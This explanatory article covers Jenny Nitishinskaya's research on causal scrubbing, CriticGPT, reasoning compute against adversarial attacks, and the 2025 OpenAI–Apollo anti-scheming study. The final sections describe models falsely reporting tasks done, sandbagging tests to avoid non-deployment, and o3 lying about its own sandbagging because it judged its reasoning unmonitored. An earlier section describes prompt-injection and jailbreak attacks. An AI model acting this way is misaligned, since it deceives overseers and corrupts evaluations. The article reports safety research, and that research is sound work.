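# Jenny Nitishinskaya's work on causal scrubbing and on training AI models not to scheme

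## Who is Jenny Nitishinskaya, and what has she worked on?

Jenny Nitishinskaya is an alignment researcher at OpenAI, where she works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. She previously worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. Almost all her published work is co-authored. Her two main works are causal scrubbing (2022), a test of whether an explanation of a neural network is right, and a 2025 study on training models not to act covertly. OpenAI ran the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

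Jenny Nitishinskaya publishes under two first names, Jenny and Evgenia. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists her as Evgenia, with the email address jenny@openai.com. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same address for "Jenny Nitishinskaya". Anyone looking up her work needs both names. The computer science bibliography dblp, in an entry last updated in February 2025, lists three papers under "Evgenia" and omits causal scrubbing, which she signed as Jenny. The post by Højmark and colleagues appeared on 21 July 2026 and is, as of late 2026, the most recent dated evidence that she works at OpenAI.

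### Redwood Research, 2022–2023

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic. Each part of the network produces numbers as it processes an input, and those numbers are called that part's activation. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For example, a language model has low loss when it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next.

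Nitishinskaya belonged to the Redwood team that worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. In 2022 the team published a way to check such explanations in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues). It involves swapping activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable and checking whether the loss changes.

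Her next paper is pure mathematics, though it bears on the same problem. When a result depends on several inputs at once, how much of it comes from each input alone, and how much from the combination? MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, start from a textbook identity for two random quantities X and Y, where E stands for the average:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov[X, Y]

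The first term on the right is the best estimate of the average product given only how X and Y behave separately. The covariance is the correction needed because X and Y vary together. The same decomposition for three quantities has five terms, one for each way of dividing the quantities into groups. The three authors regard such a sum as a form of explanation. They hope that most terms in a long decomposition will be close to zero, and that the few large ones will account for the result.

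Their own step was to replace multiplication with an arbitrary function f. The covariance then becomes a "generalized covariance":

K(X, Y) = (average of f with x and y drawn together) − (average of f with x and y drawn separately)

If two coins always land the same way up, a function f that equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match has an average of 0. If each coin's result came from a separate toss, the average would be ½. The generalized covariance is the first average minus the second, or −½, and is due entirely to the link between the coins.

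The function f can be any function, including a neural network, and repeated sampling is enough to estimate each average. Drawing the inputs separately then means feeding different inputs down different paths through the network, much as causal scrubbing does. MacLeod and colleagues make this connection in their conclusion, where they explain that the generalized covariance measures how much it mattered that two paths received their inputs together, beyond what each path contributed alone. The generalized Wick decomposition of the title measures this for one particular set of inputs, while the generalized covariance averages over many. The paper contains proofs and a short Python program but no experiment on a network, so it doesn't show whether real models would yield the short explanations MacLeod and colleagues hoped for.

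### Models that find errors in code

By mid-2024 Nitishinskaya was at OpenAI and working on a different difficulty, that of judging a model's work.

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores often come from people's ratings, so if the raters overlook an error, training rewards it.

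Nitishinskaya was one of five equal contributors to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which gave the raters a second large language model (LLM) as an assistant. The project came from OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team". Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people evaluate work they could not reliably evaluate alone.

The team's model, CriticGPT, received a question and an answer in code, and wrote comments on quoted lines of the answer. To get training code with known errors, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors were told to check that a critic model missed each one at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A separate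 reward model learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When using CriticGPT, the team could trade thoroughness against false alarms by searching over 28 candidate critiques.

Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred the model's to a human's in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on a typical critique. McAleese and colleagues concede that these reviewers sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular programming library, and that some people could surely beat the model.

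The most quoted pair of numbers comes from rechecking ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". The team ran CriticGPT over such data, most of it not code, and a contractor looked again wherever it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers about as severely only 6% of the time. The 24% counts only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, so the gap reflects both its skill at choosing which answers to recheck and its help to the person rechecking them. Either would be useful to a company cleaning its training data.

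CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, which is probably the best practical argument for the method. The team could not show that better ratings lead to a better assistant, because they judged it too expensive to train one model with critic-aided ratings and another without. They also tested only short snippets, which did not require searching through many files as programming agents now do.

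OpenAI has since moved automated review into everyday use. Its job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team whose systems review code and monitor actions for Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a developer can ask for more or less of it. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues used OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to study whether extra thinking protects a model against people trying to trick it. Both models are far behind current ones.

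The standard defence, adversarial training, trains a model on attacks its developers have thought of, which leaves it exposed to unforeseen attacks. Zaremba and colleagues did not use adversarial training. They varied how much computation the model used for reasoning and, separately, the resources available to the attacker.

Their cleanest test used mathematics problems. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring everything inside a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second model, which had up to 25 attempts and could learn from each failure. The attacks succeeded more often with more planted examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the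 reasoning grew longer. The results were similar when the model read a web page in which someone had hidden instructions.

When the requests were for harmful information, however, the attacking model usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful intent from the request and asking for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the automatic grader, which marked answers as harmful even when OpenAI's policies allowed them. This explanation seems plausible from the examples they give. It also means that the strong results come from tasks with unambiguous rules, which safety policies for real products seldom have.

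The team also hired forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). When the team replayed prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked against the lowest level and 19% against the highest, with little difference among the top three.

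Attackers can also target the model's reasoning itself. A "think less" prompt shortened the model's reasoning and made o1-mini in particular easier to fool. In the opposite failure, which the team named "nerd sniping", the model gets stuck in long, useless loops of thought. More reasoning helped on average, but attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in the median case, at every setting except the lowest.

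Later work found further limits to the effect. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit, but that longer reasoning makes models less robust when the intermediate reasoning is accessible. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, which suggests that it complements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

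### Scheming

Nitishinskaya's later work is about threats from the model itself, rather than from outside it as in these experiments. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses "scheming" to mean an AI secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Because such a model would try to hide the evidence, the study measured covert action, which is easier to see. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

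Two posts followed in 2026. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored. In the second, Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

### How much of this work is hers?

The bylines from the Redwood period don't show who did what. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the forum version of the 2022 write-up, notes that its authors are listed alphabetically, as does the Wick paper. The acknowledgements in Chan and colleagues credit Tao Lin with the software and Kshitij Sachan with contributions to early versions, but don't specify which of the eight authors did the rest.

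The OpenAI papers give slightly more evidence of her role. She shares equal credit with four others on the critics paper and with two others on the reasoning paper, for which she was also the contact. She is second author on the 2025 study, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the account "jenny" is listed twelfth of thirteen on the forum announcement by Balesni, Schoen and colleagues (2025).

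Nitishinskaya's role is clearest in the 2026 work. The March post has only two authors, Bronson Schoen at Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. The July post has eight, six of them from Apollo, and lists her as the contact. Contact authors usually play a leading part in a project, so she probably did here, but neither post credits her with a particular idea or experiment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists her among a few names for OpenAI's safety work but doesn't say what each person does.

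Her views have also reached the public mainly through jointly written texts. The few pieces she has published under her own name alone are about interpretability. One of them, *Impact stories for model internals*, is a post based on her preparation for a session she ran at a workshop for AI researchers in July and August 2023. The session was about why researchers should study model internals. Many attendees were already excited about the field, and she wanted them to work out exactly what they were aiming for.

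In a comment afterwards, Nitishinskaya wrote that she was surprised that the participants' favourite topics included mechanistic anomaly detection (flagging cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal route) and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). She had expected more scepticism about both, and added that people who chose to attend such a session were a biased sample.

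Nitishinskaya's other signed comments defend a flexible reading of causal scrubbing. She sees no reason to think that the parts engineers divide a network into, such as its attention heads (the components that move information between words), are the right units for explaining it, and she thinks researchers should feel free to divide it differently. She also objected when another writer presented one of the method's restrictions as fundamental. She thought the restriction remained only because nobody had yet got around to writing up the extension.

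## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation of a neural network, and what became of it?

Researchers who explain how a neural network works need a way to test their explanations. Before 2022, they often relied on ablation, which meant disabling part of a network and checking whether its performance suffered. They had to design each check by hand and judge for themselves what the result meant. Causal scrubbing derives the check from the explanation. The researcher writes down which parts of the network matter and what each one computes. An algorithm then makes as many of the activation swaps that the explanation permits as it can at once, to test whether performance holds up.

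### What counts as a hypothesis

Chan and colleagues define a hypothesis as a computational graph G, an interpretation graph I, and a map c from I into G.

G is a diagram of the network's calculation. Each node is a step, and each arrow carries a result from one step to the next. Researchers can draw G in more or less detail, as long as it gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset. I is a simpler diagram whose nodes a person can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?". The map c pairs each node of I with its own node in G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the matching nodes. Under the hypothesis, any node of G that c leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour.

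The map doesn't specify which activation values represent a "yes". This makes hypotheses easier to write but weakens the test, which only checks whether inputs with the same answer in I are interchangeable at the matching point in G.

The freedom to redraw G is useful because it lets a researcher, for example, split an activation into a predicted value plus an error and then claim that only the predicted value matters. But Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. G includes the calculation of the loss, so if a network makes no errors, someone could replace the whole graph with the constant zero and "explain" the network's performance without learning anything. People still have to judge whether an explanation is illuminating, because causal scrubbing can only check whether it is accurate.

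### A worked example

The 2022 write-up uses the example of a small network that receives three numbers. Parts A and B each receive all three, and part D combines the results of A, B and another part, C. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

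Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

| Part | Answer for (5, 6, 7) | Answer for (8, 0, 4) | Can their activations be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3? | yes | yes | yes |
| B: second number above 3? | yes | no | no |
| D: either above 3? | yes | yes | yes |
| C: irrelevant | – | – | yes, and with any other input |

The numbers 5 and 8 may well produce different activations in A. If the hypothesis is right, the difference doesn't affect the behaviour, because all that matters about A is whether the first number is above 3.

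The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The answer at D is "yes".
2. Pick a random input that also gives "yes" at D, say (8, 0, 4). From here on, the aim is to reproduce D's activation for this new input.
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's answer is "yes" and B's is "no". Pick a separate input for each: one whose first number is above 3 for A, say (9, 1, 2), and one whose second number is 3 or less for B, say (2, 3, 8). Pick any input at all for C.
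4. Give A the 9 as its first number, but take its other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the 3.

The network then calculates D from these mixed values. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still fit the original input, (5, 6, 7). The algorithm repeats the procedure many times and averages the loss. In a larger network, it does the same through every layer, so a single run can combine dozens of inputs.

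### Why not set activations to zero?

Replacing a part's activation with its activation on another input is called resampling ablation. It was more common to set the activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research argues that these methods test the wrong claim, because a researcher who calls a part unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the current input. They also create a slightly different network, and often give later layers values they never receive in normal use. Resampling keeps the usual range and variety of the part's activations but removes their connection to the input.

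The team's appendix illustrates the problem with an imaginary network that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2's output is zero. If a researcher sets M2's output to zero, M3 takes over and M2 appears useless. If the researcher instead gives M2 the wrong input, its activation still looks normal, so M3 doesn't take over and performance drops, which shows that the network was using M2.

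### Loss recovered

The team summarised each test as a percentage:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − original loss) × 100%

The original loss is the intact network's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the loss after all the swaps. To get the random loss, the team shuffled the network's outputs among the inputs, so that each output was unrelated to its input. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues say it is useful for comparison but means little as a fraction.

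### Parentheses

The first test was on a tiny three-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that classifies strings of up to forty parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one before opening it. The team believed from earlier work that two attention heads checked the count and whether the string began with an opening parenthesis, while a third checked the nesting. They tested this on randomly generated strings, which the network classified with 99.99% accuracy.

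| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Which three heads matter, and what each checks | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

Scores should fall as a hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail permits more swaps. The test of the full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. But the team also took the 72% score as a sign that the explanation was wrong or incomplete in places.

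The scores were hard to interpret even in this simple case. An earlier version of the hypothesis wrongly left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still scored 88%, and the team noted that they would not have noticed the mistake from the score. In another experiment, they treated a first-layer head that supplies the counting heads as unimportant by scrambling its output. The score was 84%, only four percentage points lower than when they treated the head as important.

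A co-author later pointed out a further problem in a comment. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, lower than the scrubbed network's 1.22 under the full hypothesis. This constant guess would score about 87% on the loss-recovered scale, so it would also beat the 84% result. It scores so high because the random loss is very high (4.30). Shuffling a confident network's answers makes it confidently wrong much of the time, which results in a large loss.

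The author still thought the result was meaningful. The scrubbed network remained very confident, and the author expected that adjusting its confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The author gave no measurement to support this, but conceded that the team should have published the comparison. Another commenter replied that nobody else would care about "worse-than-rock numbers" without extensive justification. The author's defence is reasonable if the question is how the network reaches its particular guesses, but a reader who sees "72% recovered" would hardly expect the network to do worse than one that ignores its input.

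### Induction heads

The second test examined induction heads, a supposedly well-understood mechanism, in a small language model with two layers of attention heads. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Durs", an induction head helps it predict "ley".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece that came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, finds an earlier piece whose preceding piece matches the current one, and copies it. An attention head does this by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copying values from the positions that match. In the simple hypothesis, queries and values depend only on the piece of text at their own position, and keys depend only on the piece before.

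The team tested this on text where induction was likely to help. A score of 0% meant the model's loss when its induction heads received an unrelated text, so the percentages measure only those heads' contribution and aren't comparable with the parenthesis scores. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered 35%.

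The team then revised the hypothesis in three steps. Accounting for the average contribution of other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%. Letting the induction heads match on the last three pieces of text instead of one raised it to 76%. Accounting for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word raised it to 86%.

This is the better demonstration of the method, because the team used each low score to find something that the simple account had left out. The 35% did not surprise them, however. When they described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper, those researchers guessed the score roughly right. Specialists evidently knew that the simple account was incomplete, and causal scrubbing measured how much was missing.

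### What the test can miss

Causal scrubbing can't tell which of two features a network uses if they always occur together in the dataset. It allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value in I, which is awkward for continuous quantities such as a proportion, and it can't test a claim if the dataset has no second input with the required property. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters automatically scores 100%, because it permits no disruptive swaps. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis is specific.

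The amount of computation required is another obstacle, because the algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. When asked about this, Redwood confirmed the problem and mentioned several efforts to fix it.

More seriously, a false hypothesis can pass. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut and has other parts that suppress the shortcut when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the shortcut works, those parts only hurt performance. A hypothesis that ignores them will overstate how much the shortcut contributes, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out something else that matters.

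The team saw a related effect in the parenthesis network, where a more detailed version of their claim about the nesting head raised the score from 77% to 84%, even though extra detail should have lowered it. The new version drew several components of an activation from different strings, which diluted stray signals that had been hurting performance. The team did not consider the improvement genuine, and proposed adding an adversary who could insist that the components be drawn from the same string whenever the hypothesis allowed it. This would return the score to 77%.

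Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures systematically in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They built small artificial graphs whose workings they knew, so they could tell whether a hypothesis was true. The method worked well on a task of adding four digits, where hypotheses scored worse the more of the order of addition they got wrong.

It failed on another graph, which added a list of numbers but always gave a total 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false hypothesis that the graph did not use this last number. Swapping it at random removed the error in a quarter of cases, doubled it to 4 in another quarter, and left it at 2 in the rest. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100%. They call this "cancellation", and recommend checking the loss on each input instead of relying on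 the average. Cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly on the task, because swaps can then improve some of its answers.

### Was the bar too high?

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, welcomed causal scrubbing when it appeared but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit (a part of a network that performs a recognisable task). Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's eight authors, answered this objection in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls*. Causal scrubbing computes a bold prediction of the hypothesis, that all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. Shlegeris could not see how the hypothesis could be true if performance did change. Some false hypotheses still pass because they make true predictions. He regretted that the team had presented the method as a test of hypotheses rather than a way to derive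 such a prediction.

This seems right for a hypothesis that is supposed to be exactly true. Most explanations are approximations, though, and Shlegeris admitted being unsure how bad a middling score is. The nesting head, for example, classifies a string as unbalanced if it finds a fault at any position, and causal scrubbing drew a separate input for each of up to forty positions. A small inaccuracy in the description of one position could therefore change the answer for the whole string. A low score may reflect one small error that the test amplifies or a thoroughly mistaken explanation, and the percentage doesn't show which.

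Shlegeris explained this doubt further in a 2023 comment on Redwood Research's post. He wrote that his biggest regret about the project was thinking that he knew how to interpret its scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. Given the scores the team actually got, he thought the explanations could be either good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

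In a later review, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a solid contribution and its measure of explanation quality by far the most reasonable one. But he considered its main results negative. He said they had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later, and that he was glad of this. He no longer expected anyone to produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples, and wished the team had never tried to. He thought the method had attracted little follow-up because it was annoying to implement, it made researchers' explanations look bad, and the field wasn't very concerned with checking whether its explanations were faithful.

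The published experiments are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. They covered two very small networks, although the review also mentions mediocre results on a published account of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, identifies who receives something in a sentence. One researcher replied to the review, agreeing with its overall assessment but listing several later uses. This researcher had written a separate implementation and found that published explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. So some explanations do pass, at least for small networks that perform cleanly defined tasks.

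### Causal abstraction and automated circuit discovery

Researchers around Stanford were already developing a similar idea, causal abstraction, when Redwood published its post. Redwood's team knew of this work and considered it different in important ways, but forgot to cite it.

Like causal scrubbing, causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler diagram and replaces activations with ones from other inputs. But it makes the same replacement in both the network and the diagram, then checks whether their outputs still agree. In the three-number example, suppose the input is (5, 0, 7) and a researcher replaces A's activation with the one for (1, 0, 4). The diagram now gives "no", because neither number is above 3, so the network's output should change to "no" as well. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it only makes replacements that should leave the behaviour intact.

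Deliberately changing the answer directly tests whether A controls the output as the hypothesis implies. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, a Redwood researcher replied that the idea might be good, but that the tests could push the network into states it never normally enters, so a correct explanation might fail. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that causal scrubbing and causal abstractions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. Garriga-Alonso was also an author of causal scrubbing.

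The Stanford line of work has since grown into a general theory. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and include causal scrubbing among the methods it unifies.

Both approaches depend on someone proposing a good hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is actually there. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this problem. It finds a candidate circuit by starting with the complete graph of a network and working backwards from the output, removing each connection whose removal barely changes the result.

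In a comment on Redwood's post, one of ACDC's developers said that causal scrubbing had inspired ACDC and that the two methods generally suit different stages of a project. ACDC finds the parts of a network that seem to matter but doesn't identify what they compute. A researcher can then propose what each part computes and test those proposals with causal scrubbing. Both methods take a lot of computation, because causal scrubbing has to follow many paths and ACDC has to test many connections.

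Redwood released its code for causal scrubbing, and a toolkit described in Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* includes a causal scrubbing script alongside other tests.

The problem that causal scrubbing was meant to solve remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that similar false findings abound in interpretability research, and that even methods based on causal interventions can produce them.

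## What did the 2025 study train models to do, and how well did it work?

The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research set out to train two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deceive the people they worked for, and then to search for cases where the training had failed. It relied on what the models did and the chains of thought they wrote while doing it, whereas causal scrubbing tests claims about the activations inside a network. Both models were in everyday use in 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

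In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that OpenAI asked Apollo for help in reducing scheming after Apollo had measured it in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI led most of the training and supplied the infrastructure, while Apollo built training tasks and led evaluations and analysis. Nitishinskaya was on the OpenAI side. OpenAI normally hides its models' full reasoning from outsiders, but it gave Apollo limited access to the reasoning of both models throughout the project.

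### Why measure covert action?

Full scheming requires an AI to pursue its hidden goals consistently across many situations. Apollo did not think the models of 2025 could do that over long periods. They had loose preferences, such as a strong pull towards completing tasks, rather than settled goals.

The team therefore measured covert action instead. A model acts covertly if it skips part of a job but reports the whole job as finished, hides a mistake the user needs to know about, or makes a promise it already plans to break. Honest errors don't count. Most test scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps.

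Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that even if the covert-action rate fell to zero, researchers might learn very little about the scheming he fears. He expects that scheming to come from long tasks, in which a model learns that money or computing power helps with almost everything and starts withholding information to get more of it. A model could reason its way to this behavior without connecting it to the small, obvious lies it had learned to avoid. Measuring covert actions as a stand-in for scheming is more useful for ruling methods out, since a method that can't stop small lies is unlikely to stop elaborate ones.

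If developers penalise every lie they catch, the model may become honest or may get better at not being caught. Its record looks equally clean in both cases, a problem that doesn't arise when training against errors such as bad arithmetic. The team hoped to avoid this by teaching the model reasons for honesty along with the behaviour.

### Deliberative alignment and the rules

The 2025 study used deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced as a way to make models refuse harmful requests. Developers had previously used written rules in training only to label or score a model's answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the results. In deliberative alignment, the model learns from chains of thought that state the rules and apply them to the case, so it learns both the text of the rules and how to use them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple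 cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, works through the relevant policy and refuses.

For the 2025 study, the team replaced those policies with an anti-scheming specification of about a page. Its main rule, labelled AS1, forbids covert action and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Most of the other rules close off ways around AS1:

- The model must report breaches of AS1, and treat doubtful cases as breaches.
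- If it can't follow the rules and do the task, it must refuse and raise the problem openly.
- It must volunteer its reasoning and intentions to people, and leave unclear questions of principle to them.
- The rules apply in unfamiliar situations too, and no appeal to the greater good can override them.

The team kept the rules general because they feared that a model would memorise a long list of forbidden acts and learn nothing about cases outside it. They fixed the text about a month into the project and never revised it in response to test results. If they had added a rule whenever a test exposed a gap, the scores would have improved without showing how the model would behave in situations nobody had thought of. The team did little to find out which wording works best, and Hobbhahn thought someone should study this.

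### The training tasks

The training covered only one kind of misconduct, secretly breaking a rule. Each task gave the model a rule and a job it could not finish without breaking that rule. Before the training, the models very often broke the rule secretly. The team wanted them to stop and tell someone about the conflict.

A model could get full marks on such tasks by refusing everything, and a specification that calls for refusal in doubtful cases might well encourage that. The team therefore added almost identical tasks in which the model had to find an honest way to resolve the conflict and do the work. To score well on both kinds of task, a model had to finish the job when it could do so openly and refuse when it couldn't.

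In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, Hobbhahn (2025) also described how the team checked that the tasks were sound. They ran one copy of a model with strict instructions never to lie or cheat, and another with instructions always to do both. If the honest copy failed a task or the dishonest copy didn't misbehave, the task was probably confusing or broken.

### The training, step by step

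1. The model attempts the training tasks with the specification in view, and writes out its reasoning as it goes.
2. The team keeps only the responses in which the model took no covert action and its reasoning relied on the rules. As an illustration, Hobbhahn suggested that 10,000 responses might shrink to 1,000.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the selected reasoning and actions with the specification removed. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
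4. Reinforcement learning continues on similar tasks. The reward depends only on what the model does, and the grader ignores its reasoning.

Hobbhahn compared the fine-tuning to training wheels. Fine-tuning gives the model a habit of consulting the rules, and reinforcement learning then lets it practise reasoning on its own. He said the team needed both stages, as OpenAI had in its original work on the method.

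The grader ignores the reasoning because a model rewarded for virtuous-looking thoughts might learn to write them for show. Fine-tuning, however, trains the reasoning directly, and Hobbhahn admitted that it puts "words into the model's mouth". After training, the models usually cited the correct rule when they declined to deceive. But the fine-tuning examples were selected for such citations, so the citations show that the models learned the rules and are only weak evidence that the rules explain their behaviour.

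### The tests

Covert rule-breaking on the training tasks fell to roughly zero, as expected, since the models had practised on them. A separate suite of 26 evaluations, containing more than 180 scenarios, was more informative. Different researchers built it independently of the training tasks, using different methods. The evaluations covered behaviours including sabotage, false reports, deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") and cheating the scoring system ("reward hacking").

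One evaluation gave models impossible programming tasks, such as compressing a file to an unattainably small size. A model might falsely claim success and describe an invented quantum compression algorithm. Another gave the model a very long checklist, which models tended to abandon partway through and then report as complete. In a third, the model took measurements and reported them to an auditor, and a truthful report could lead regulators to shut down the organisation it worked for. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes this third evaluation in detail.

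Some scenarios pressed the model hard towards a goal, and others gave it no goal at all. In one transcript from a scenario with no goal, the model learned during an arithmetic test that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to work out the right answers and then get some wrong on purpose. In another, o3 was asked whether a record of its own earlier sandbagging showed sandbagging. It recognised that it did, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its chain of thought, and answered that it didn't. Such cases were rare. Pressure made covert action more common, but the team did not publish a breakdown by level of pressure because the groups would have been small and the boundaries between them arbitrary.

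### Counting the cases

The scenarios were designed so that a model's actions alone would usually reveal covert behaviour. But a confused model can take the same actions by accident, so people read the full chain of thought for every flagged case and counted only those in which the model clearly reasoned its way to the deception. Hobbhahn says the reading took about six people several days, working full-time.

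Reading o3's chains of thought was difficult. Even before the anti-scheming training, they were full of words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow", used in ways that nobody fully understood. The longest was about the length of *Macbeth*. In some, the model went back and forth between honesty and deception for pages, then acted without stating a decision.

The published rates are low estimates because the readers left out ambiguous cases. Hobbhahn guessed that a looser standard would roughly double all of them. The effect can be far larger on a single test. When Apollo Research later tightened its definition of deception for the impossible programming task, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 dropped from 57% to 2.1%.

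A strict standard counts deception only when the model spells out its intention, so a model that learned to deceive without doing so would appear to have improved. If Hobbhahn is right that the looser standard doubles the rates both before and after training, such hidden deception can't account for much of the fall, but his figure was an offhand guess.

### Results

Across the test suite, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each case. This is a large effect for training on a single kind of misconduct, and Hobbhahn called it somewhat better than he had expected. Part of the reduction may come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

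The scenarios were built to make deception tempting, so o3's 13% rate before training doesn't show how often it deceived ordinary users. The rates also depend heavily on which tests are averaged. When Apollo Research later compared o3 with GPT-5 in 24 environments, o3's rate was 5.12% and GPT-5's was 2.46%. In the 2025 study, the team ran the same tests before and after training, so the fall in the rates is more informative than either the earlier or the later rates alone.

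The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use. OpenAI has an internal test of realistic chats that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Deception on this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that these figures aren't directly comparable with those from the main suite, because they were measured differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the fall was smaller.

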